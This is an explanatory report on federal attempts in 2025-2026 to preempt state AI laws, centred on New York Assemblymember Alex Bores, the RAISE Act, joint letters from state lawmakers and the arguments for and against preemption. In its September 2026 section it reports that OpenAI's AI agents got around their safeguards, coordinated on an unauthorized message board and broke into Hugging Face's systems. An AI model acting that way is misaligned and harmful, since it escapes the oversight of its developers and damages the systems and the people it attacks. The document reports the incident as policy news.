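# Alex Bores and state lawmakers' opposition to federal preemption of AI laws

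## What were the federal proposals to block state AI laws, and who is Alex Bores?

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so state rules lose their force when Congress forbids states to regulate something. Courts can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress never mentioned the states. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have made four main attempts to use preemption, or pressure with a similar effect, against state laws on artificial intelligence. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, publicly opposed these attempts and co-wrote one of the laws they put at risk, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

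Congress preempts state law fairly often, normally by setting a federal rule. That rule can be a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. But Congress had passed no general AI law. Members had introduced scores of AI bills by May 2025, according to a news report carried by MarketBeat, but few had made real progress. The exception was a bill raising penalties for spreading intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. State legislatures had written most of the country's AI-specific law, so blocking their laws would have left many subjects covered only by general law on matters like fraud and discrimination.

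### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a clause in the 2025 reconciliation bill, the large tax and spending bill that carried much of President Trump's agenda. On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved text stating that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years (Nextgov, *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*, 2025). Automated decision systems include software that scores or sorts people, such as job applicants or tenants. The clause covered both existing and new laws, and applied to cities as well as states.

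Republicans changed the wording before the full House passed the bill, 215 to 214, on May 22. The revised ban covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", but exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The commerce phrase probably narrowed the ban little, since nearly every commercial AI product crosses state lines.

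The moratorium was a ban on enforcement, so states could still have passed AI laws. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought it unlikely that they would. She opposed the clause and interpreted it broadly, but her list of endangered laws is still the most useful guide to what was at stake. It includes California's requirement that developers disclose their training data, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and bans on rent-setting software in Colorado and several cities. It also includes civil remedies for victims of sexually explicit deepfakes, limits on AI fakes in election ads, and rules on how state agencies buy and use commercial AI. She wrote only that the moratorium "could" affect Tennessee's law protecting performers' voices from imitation.

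The moratorium was part of a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Senate rules exclude provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is only incidental. In remarks carried by MarketBeat, John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, said the clause sounded to him "like a policy change" and was unlikely to survive. Senate Republicans then rewrote it. According to Cantwell, their June 5 text made accepting the ten-year moratorium a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. A condition on federal money is easier to justify as a budget matter than an outright ban. At least on paper, the change would also have let a state keep enforcing its laws if it gave up the money. The Senate removed the provision before the bill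 became law in July 2025.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to add one to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defense bill every year, so a provision that gets in has a good chance of becoming law. Because the NDAA is ordinary legislation, it is not subject to the budget test that had troubled the moratorium, but it needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Preemption never made it into the bill, so there is no enacted clause whose scope and duration can be compared with the moratorium's.

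Trump acted without Congress on December 11, when the White House issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed federal agencies to work against state laws in other ways until Congress passed one.

The first is litigation. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, the task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026.

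The second method was to put conditions on federal funding. The Secretary of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list would lose access to BEAD funds not used for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might have to sign an agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

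Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a proposed statement on this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Under the proposal, federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

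None of this repeals a state law, and the order has no end date because it contains no ban to expire. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order is partly consistent with that view, since it asks White House advisers to draft preemption legislation for Congress. That legislation was to exempt state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own use of AI. The exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law. A state with an AI law therefore has to decide whether keeping it is worth the risk of lawsuits and lost grants.

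### The Great American AI Act

The fourth attempt had Democratic support. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). It would bar some state laws and impose federal duties on the largest AI developers.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar states from acting to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Unlike the moratorium, it would prevent states from even keeping such laws in effect, but it covers a much narrower subject. "Development" means what a developer does before releasing a model: setting training goals, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for release. States would keep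 their laws of general application, their common law remedies, and any rule on activities "upon or after" deployment. The bar would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Most of the laws on Cantwell's list concern the use of AI and would fall outside this clause. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names two California laws that the draft would preempt, the one on training data in full and one on watermarking in part. It lists three others separately as laws the draft would "federalize": California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. All three are safety laws for frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill text does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. The draft would therefore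 preempt these three laws too, but it would provide federal counterparts.

Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft in that form. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from it, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would bar only "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed replacing the bar with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand, Broadband Breakfast reported.

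### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores holds a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, where he specialized in machine learning, the branch of computing behind today's AI systems. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data analytics company with large government contracts, first as a data scientist and later as a lead on its US government business. He then held management jobs at two smaller technology firms. Voters on Manhattan's Upper East Side elected him to the State Assembly in November 2022, and he took office in January 2023. In October 2025 he entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, and he finished second in the June 2026 Democratic primary.

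Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the Assembly on March 5, 2025. Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, introduced it in the Senate three weeks later, and both chambers passed it in June. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

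Governor Kathy Hochul took almost all the time the law gave her to decide on the bill. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modeled on California's SB 53, which that state's governor had signed in September. Bores, Gounardes and their colleagues resisted. The two sides agreed to use the California law as a base and add some stricter terms, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to match the agreement. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

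The amended act is mostly a law about disclosure. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs cross. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework describing in detail how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, protects its unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators, and review it every year;
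- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours where someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York allows three days for an ordinary incident report, while California allows 15. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. Only the state attorney general can sue under the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

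### How each attempt threatened the RAISE Act

The Senate was considering the moratorium the same month New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The House text would have covered the act, which explicitly regulates AI models. The exception for criminal penalties would not have applied, because the act relies on civil ones. Hochul could still have signed the act, but the attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035. Under the Senate version, New York would have had to choose between enforcing the act and receiving broadband money.

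The NDAA attempt came while the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision. A broad federal ban could have made her signature pointless. How much of the act it would have blocked depends on wording that never became law.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the executive order, which told the Commerce Department to look for laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in breach of the Constitution. The order closely fits the final act, because disclosure requirements were what remained after the ban on dangerous releases was removed. Opponents could argue that the act forces companies to speak, or that New York is regulating work done largely in other states. Trump also asked the communications regulator to consider a federal disclosure standard, which would be a further threat to the act if it were adopted and survived in court.

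GAAIA is the only one of the four proposals whose sponsors singled out the RAISE Act in writing, and the only one that would have replaced it with something similar. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan uses New York's thresholds of $500 million and 10²⁶ operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It adds mandatory audits by licensed private organizations and lets state attorneys general sue under the federal law. New York could still have helped with enforcement, but for three years it could not have set stricter rules on development. Its lawyers might have saved the act's requirements for incident reports and reports at a model's release, since these arguably concern activity "upon or after" deployment. The safety framework would have been harder to defend because it deals largely with what a company does before release.

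The FRONTIER Act is milder still. Its preemption clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The RAISE Act covers the same functions, so the clause's effect on it depends heavily on the word "new". Read plainly, the clause spares the RAISE Act, which New York enacted in 2025, but stops the legislature from adding to it.

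## What did Bores do to bring state lawmakers together?

Bores brought state lawmakers together mainly by founding Frontier AI Legislators, a private group chat where Democrats from several states compare AI bills and the lobbying against them. He also signed at least two joint letters against preemption, but other lawmakers led both, and he is not known to have led any others or recruited signers. In September 2026 he joined sponsors of California's and Illinois's AI safety laws in a public statement that asked AI companies to slow down but did not address preemption.

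### The letters of May 2025

Bores opposed the moratorium early. He and Gounardes issued a statement against it on May 12, the day before the House committee took up the text (Bores and Gounardes, 2025). But only the two of them issued it, and other lawmakers started the joint letters.

In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025) urged the public on May 14 to call or write to their members of Congress. The listed authors were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and eight legislators from seven states, including Kristen Gonzalez of New York, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland and Monique Priestley of Vermont. Bores was not listed.

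Much of this open letter answered Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had argued in the online publication Lawfare that a patchwork of state rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. Gonzalez and colleagues replied that American and Chinese developers use the same methods and similar data, so neither side will gain a lasting lead, and that the cost of obeying state laws is trivial for the largest companies. They criticized their opponents for not estimating that cost, but gave no estimate either. Their stronger point was that, without a federal AI law, the choice was between a patchwork and very little regulation. They also cited an earlier open letter in which 62 legislators from 32 states had defended state AI laws, which shows that lawmakers were already working together across state lines, whether or not Bores was involved.

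Bores did sign the next letter. Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, organized it and sent it to House Speaker Mike Johnson on May 15, according to City & State's *NY lawmakers ask House GOP not to block AI regulations*. No Republicans signed, nor did the leaders of either chamber. Gonzalez sent copies to seven New York Republicans in the US House, which passed the reconciliation bill by a single vote a week later.

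In *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium*, Gonzalez, Otis and Krueger (2025) and their fellow signers objected to an exemption that other critics mostly passed over. The moratorium would have spared state laws that remove legal obstacles to AI, so states could have loosened their rules but not tightened them. The signers also objected that New York would lose control over its own agencies' use of automated decision systems. As examples of harm, they cited the death by suicide of a Florida 14-year-old after months of talking to a companion chatbot, and a lawsuit accusing UnitedHealthcare of using an algorithm to cut off care. They did not mention the RAISE Act or the catastrophic risks it addresses.

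The best figure for the number of signers is 56, though sources differ. Route Fifty's *New York lawmakers ask House GOP not to block AI regulations* (2025), a copy of City & State's story, gives 53, while City & State's own corrected version gives 56. Gonzalez's press release from the day after the letter, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter* (2025), gives 55, which matches a copy of the letter (Gonzalez, 2025) that omits Senator Brian Kavanagh. The copy on the Senate's website includes Kavanagh and has 57 names, but Senator Michelle Hinchey appears twice. Both copies list Bores but not Gounardes, his partner on the RAISE Act, and City & State corrected its story to say that Gounardes had not signed.

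Five days later, 35 California legislators wrote to Johnson and to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assemblymember, signed first, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, also signed. Unlike the New York letter, this one had Republican support, and it made the most developed legal argument of the May letters. The legislators relied on *Murphy v. NCAA* (California Legislature, 2025). In that 2018 case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, holding that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. Congress can override state law by regulating private companies itself, but the moratorium set no rules for AI companies and only restrained states. The legislators concluded that it was "likely unconstitutional". No court ruled on the question, because Congress never enacted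 the moratorium.

### The national letters

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that advocates for policy on AI and other new technologies, announced the three largest letters and helped organize at least two of them.

On June 3, 2025, 260 lawmakers from all 50 states asked Congress in a letter to drop the moratorium. Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate, led the effort, according to Chris MacKenzie's announcement for ARI, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. ARI organized the letter with Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

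The signers wrote that state and local governments respond to new technology faster than Congress, as StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reported. They also cited Congress's failure to act and said a freeze would come just when states needed to experiment. ARI was probably less opposed to preemption than many of the signers. Its president, Brad Carson, said there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time.

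Neither MacKenzie nor StateScoop mentioned Bores, and it is unclear whether he was one of the 260. Later that month, a bipartisan group of state lawmakers wrote to the Senate majority leader to object to the Senate's revised version, which tied the moratorium to broadband money. Raw Story's *'Reject this'* covered that letter but did not mention Bores either, and it is unclear whether he signed it.

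ARI announced the second national letter on November 24, 2025, a week after news broke that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was trying to put preemption into the NDAA. The signers opposed any preemption language in the bill. MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) counted 280 signers. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, gave the number as "over 290", but his figures for each party add up to 280. The most likely explanation is that more people signed after ARI had worked out the party split. MacKenzie did not identify any leaders, and again it is unclear whether Bores signed.

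Bores did sign the third letter, which opposed the preemption clause in GAAIA. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published it with the full list of signers on June 16, 2026. Michael Moore, a Democratic state senator from Massachusetts, and Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator from Ohio, organized and wrote the letter with ARI, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Senator Michael Moore's office, 2026).

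The table gives the party split of each national letter, using the figures from ARI and from Moore's office.

| Letter | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | States | Did Bores sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June 2025 | 129 | 130 | 1 | 50 | Unclear |
| NDAA, November 2025 | 176 | 103 | 1 | 43 | Unclear |
| GAAIA, June 2026 | 104 | 98 | 1 | 42 | Yes |

The campaign against GAAIA concentrated on Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. In the month before the letter, ARI and groups including Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Encode collected thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Having a Massachusetts senator lead the letter probably also helped focus the campaign on the state.

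The signers of the GAAIA letter overstated one point when they wrote that the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The criticism was fair for state laws on training data or discrimination, but the draft did offer federal counterparts to state laws on frontier AI. The signers listed the kinds of state law they thought were in danger, such as rules on copyrighted training material and consumer privacy, but left out safety laws for frontier AI. If Bores had shaped the letter, one would expect it to mention the RAISE Act or its subject.

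The list of signers doesn't suggest that he recruited for it either. Only eight New Yorkers signed, compared with 28 people from Vermont and 17 from Illinois, and six of the eight had signed Gonzalez's letter a year earlier. This is weak evidence, since Bores was in the last weeks of a congressional primary and may have had little time to ask colleagues.

### Frontier AI Legislators

Bores founded Frontier AI Legislators in 2025 as a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. When Axios reported on it in March 2026, the chat had nine members, none of them Republicans, from New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont, California and Rhode Island. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* identified four members: Bores, Wiener, Bauer-Kahan and Priestley.

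Members share the wording of their bills, so a lawmaker in one state can adapt text from another. They also tell each other what industry lobbyists have said to them. Bores said lobbyists were going from state to state, sometimes "saying different things to different people". A legislator told by a company that a clause is unworkable can ask in the chat whether the same company has accepted it elsewhere. Bauer-Kahan said members use the chat to ask, "Are the lobbyists telling us all the same things?"

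Priestley told Axios that a state legislature often has only one or two people leading on AI, facing some of the largest companies in the world, and called this "a very isolating experience". She said the chat made her less intimidated about working on bills that would attract heavy lobbying. Members of Vermont's part-time citizen legislature have far less staff to check lobbyists' claims than California legislators do.

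Bores also wanted state laws to be more alike. He told Axios that the states should be "somewhat coordinated" and that any differences between them should be intentional. He had already tried this on a smaller scale with a New York law that stops employers from claiming inventions their workers make in their own time. In *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said he copied California's version exactly, and technology companies ended up supporting the law even though it limited them, because it created no extra work. The chat lets its members align their bills while they are still drafts. Bores said they were coordinating "on a national standard given the failures of Congress to do that".

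This makes the chat relevant to preemption, because federal lawmakers who want to override state laws often complain that those laws conflict. But Axios did not report that the chat's members used it to organize letters or lobby Congress. All four known members had publicly opposed the moratorium by May 20, 2025. Bores and Priestley did so in the letters they signed or co-wrote that month, and Bauer-Kahan and Wiener did so in California's. Bores seems to have gathered people who already agreed with him about the moratorium.

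It isn't clear whether the chat existed before the Senate voted down the moratorium in July 2025. Axios reported only that it was founded that year. Bores said that members' concerns influenced a decision about third-party audits while he and Gounardes were working on the RAISE Act, but they worked on it from early 2025 until December, first in the legislature and then in negotiations with Hochul. The chat predates the Senate vote if that decision came in the spring, but it may have started after the vote if the decision came during the talks with Hochul.

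The chat had no Republicans, unlike the national letters, which each had about a hundred or more Republican signers. In 2025 Priestley and Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative from Utah, became co-leaders of a bipartisan alternative, the National Task Force on State AI Policy, according to Future Caucus' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*. Future Caucus, the nonprofit that hosts the task force, encourages younger politicians to work across party lines. Priestley and Fiefia both signed the GAAIA letter in 2026. A small group of Democrats can probably speak more freely about lobbyists and unfinished bills, but it gives its members no direct contact with the Republicans who controlled Congress at the time.

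In September 2026, after losing his primary, Bores launched Who Decides, a nonprofit meant to help AI advocacy groups trusted by Democrats agree on a minimum shared agenda. It is his most expensive organizing project, though it is not aimed at state lawmakers. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, reported that the nonprofit had raised $10 million, hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027 and would work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states. Bores said he would talk to anyone, but only Democratic politicians had approached him by then.

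### The September 2026 joint statement

On September 3, 2026, Bores and four other state legislators called on the companies developing frontier AI to agree on a common pace. The others were Gounardes, Wiener, and the Illinois sponsors of SB 315, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen. Together, the five had sponsored the three state laws that the GAAIA draft would have replaced with federal duties. All except Wiener had signed the letter against that draft in June.

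The immediate cause was a security incident. According to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, OpenAI's AI agents had got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was also releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what the company calls "critical" cybersecurity risk.

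In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate its terms together, and outside parties could verify compliance. The framework would last until safety progress had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems. The five legislators thought such coordination was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. They left the hardest details to the companies, including how to measure safety progress and what should happen to a company that broke the agreement.

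The legislators addressed the statement to companies and asked Congress for nothing, so it was not a letter against preemption. They did add that a voluntary agreement should not replace state, federal or international action. The statement is still the clearest public example of Bores working with lawmakers from other states on frontier AI. His name comes first among the signers, but the lead sponsors from the three states are listed alphabetically, so the order is little evidence of who drafted it.

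## What did Bores argue, and how do supporters of preemption answer?

Bores accepts some preemption. He has said since 2025 that Congress should set most AI rules, but should leave states free to set their own until it does. Even under a federal law, he would usually let states set stricter rules. Many supporters of preemption also want a federal law, but they want it to replace state rules, and some would block state rules before Congress has written any of its own.

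### What Bores would accept

In May 2025 Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that AI regulation should be federal, but added, "Come back to me when it is." He invited any member of Congress to copy his bill. A month later he told WXXI News (2025) that Washington had done nothing and that states could experiment in the meantime. Days after Trump signed the December executive order, Bores told NPR that Congress should pass a law and make it the national standard (UPR, *President Trump moves to block state AI laws*).

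A national standard can either let states pass stronger rules or prevent them from doing so. Bores came closest to choosing between these options in May 2026, in the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*. Asked whether states should be able to pass stronger rules than the federal ones, he answered, "In most cases. It depends on the specifics of it." He therefore prefers to let states go further, but might accept federal limits on some subjects, though he didn't say which.

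Bores's campaign released an AI plan for Congress in February 2026. The plan included a national version of the RAISE Act with mandatory independent safety testing, according to NBC News' *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*. New York's law does not require such testing. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that the plan also covered chatbots used by children, data privacy, deepfakes and data centers. Neither outlet reported whether the plan would override state laws. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the plan remained a campaign platform.

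GAAIA was a harder test of his position than the moratorium, because it offered federal rules in return for preemption. Bores signed the joint letter against the draft but does not appear to have explained his objections publicly. *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026), published the same day ARI published the letter, attacked the AI industry's election spending but mentioned neither the draft nor preemption. Still, his opposition fits what he said in May, since the draft would have blocked stricter state rules on model development.

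### The speed of AI

Bores's first objection to the moratorium was its length. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, wrote that AI "can't be declared 'safe' and then left unmonitored for a decade". They warned of a "regulatory vacuum" in which AI systems could discriminate against or manipulate people while states could not respond.

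"Vacuum" was an overstatement. The best reply came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He pointed out to a House subcommittee that September that states can already use their general laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security against harmful uses of AI (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). But those laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, so they are little help with the mass-casualty risks the RAISE Act addresses. Bores told NPR that he had in mind the tobacco companies, which knew before anyone else that cigarettes caused cancer, denied it and kept selling them.

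Supporters of preemption also think that how quickly AI is developing is a reason for states to wait. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organizations asked Congress to temporarily bar some state laws. They argued that this would give Congress time to write a national framework without setting permanent rules before people fully understood the technology.

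Bores answers that states correct their mistakes faster than Congress does. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, he said New York passed 774 laws in 2023 while Congress passed 27, and that the state regularly rewrites its laws or lets them expire. Those totals include laws on every subject, so they are weak evidence of how well either body would regulate AI. Colorado is a better example. It passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and later replaced it with a lighter one. Thierer cited the delay as evidence that the law was costly and confusing. He may be right, but Colorado fixed the problem without Congress.

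Bores's objection is weaker against GAAIA's three-year bar than against a ten-year one. But Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that three years could still matter a great deal. He is less worried about the laws the draft would cancel than about losing those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable. He also fears that Congress might never update its own rules.

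### Blocking state laws without a federal one

Bores's strongest argument is that Congress should not stop states from acting when, as he told NPR, it "can't get [its] act together to pass one law". This argument applies fully to the moratorium, which offered no federal rules in place of state ones.

Bores was less persuasive about the executive order. Three days before Trump signed it, Gounardes and Bores (2025) responded in *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*, mostly by accusing Trump of serving "Big Tech billionaires". After the signing, Bores said Trump was "throwing the door wide open" to out-of-control AI development, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. He also told NPR that no one could have thought the state laws onerous, because no one had sued over them. But California's SB 53 had not yet taken effect and Hochul had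 not yet signed the RAISE Act, so companies had little reason to sue over either.

History mostly supports Bores's argument that federal rules should replace any state laws Congress overrides. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress does not usually override state technology laws without putting federal rules in their place. When many states considered their own nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food companies asked for preemption, and Congress wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. Congress authorized federal car emissions standards in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, though it let California seek a waiver.

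The federal law that replaces state laws can be weak. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in effect for less than a month when President Obama signed a much milder federal version. Supporters of preemption also have two better precedents for leaving a market lightly regulated. In 1978 Congress reduced federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their fares and routes. Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access. Neither law closely matches the moratorium, because airlines still had a federal safety regulator and a ban on taxes doesn't affect safety rules.

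Thierer told Congress that it could consider light federal rules, such as transparency requirements, while blocking state ones. In March 2026 the White House asked for a national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones", but did not tie the request to any bill, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

The GAAIA draft is a much better answer to Bores because it includes federal duties. Bullock called its safety framework the best yet proposed in Congress. He gave the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. California can't realistically demand more, but the draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

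Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to apply its preemption clause to state laws that the draft did not replace, including Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He would accept a bill that overrode only state laws with a federal equivalent. Such a bill would address Bores's complaint about blocking state laws without offering a replacement, but it would not satisfy his wish to let states go further than federal law.

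### Who sets the common standard

Bores also argued that states could prevent a patchwork themselves. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he loved the idea of a compact between states and that one standard was "way better" for companies. Lawmakers from about six states who were working on frontier AI bills were already "all on a group text", he said, but he thought one state had to pass a law before the others could match it. The group text was probably Frontier AI Legislators or a forerunner, which would mean the chat began before the Senate voted down the moratorium.

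Thierer's main objection, which applies even if the states agree with each other, is that a company selling the same model everywhere will tend to follow the strictest rules of any large state, so those rules become national in practice. He counted more than 130 AI measures under consideration in New York and almost 50 in California, and said the two states "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". The R Street coalition added that this weakens democratic accountability. Coordination could make that problem worse, since a few Democrats in a private chat might agree on rules that affect companies and customers in Texas, where residents can't vote those lawmakers out.

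Bores would reply that state rules are meant to be temporary. He told Tech Brew he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. That is a reasonable goal, but reaching it depends on Congress, whose inaction he complains about.

Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded from past cases that one state's influence alone does not justify preemption. The state's rule should also be flawed and have a real chance of becoming the national standard. In September 2025, they saw no AI law that met all these conditions. A national standard set by states is more plausible now that California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier AI laws, but it is harder to argue that those laws are badly flawed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones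 that mirrored industry practice had become law. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) also found that lawmakers were moving from broad AI bills to more targeted ones.

### What a second state law costs

The R Street coalition argued that differing state laws raise compliance costs, that consumers end up paying them, and that startups are least able to absorb them. Some Democratic governors share the concern. Thierer quoted Hochul, who said three months before signing the RAISE Act that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Bores agrees in principle, telling Tech Brew, "If 50 states have 50 different rules forever, that is not good," but he denied that the country was anywhere near that point. Neither Thierer nor the coalition gave a figure for the cost.

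The RAISE Act and California's SB 53 make a useful test because the largest developers have to follow both.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with a new model | Yes | Yes |
| Hire outside evaluators | No, only disclose their use | No, only disclose their use |
| Report an ordinary safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
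| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

Bullock described the transparency provisions of the two laws as "substantially identical". A company can probably write one safety framework for both states, with some extra detail for New York, though it also has to report incidents faster and deal with a second regulator. These are small burdens for the very large companies the RAISE Act covers, and the coalition's point about startups does not apply to that law. The point is stronger for measures like Colorado's original law, which covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Thierer warned that companies could face dozens of definitions of terms such as "high risk" AI.

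However, the overlap is weak evidence that states will align their laws voluntarily. The RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53 largely because Hochul insisted on using California's text, and Bores told the New York Editorial Board that her changes "did significantly water down the bill". Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, the AI industry super PAC that campaigned against Bores, told NBC News that the original bill was "a clear example of the patchwork". Illinois has since required outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Bores wants states to share a standard but also takes pride in New York having the strongest law, and these aims conflict.

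### A national market and competition with China

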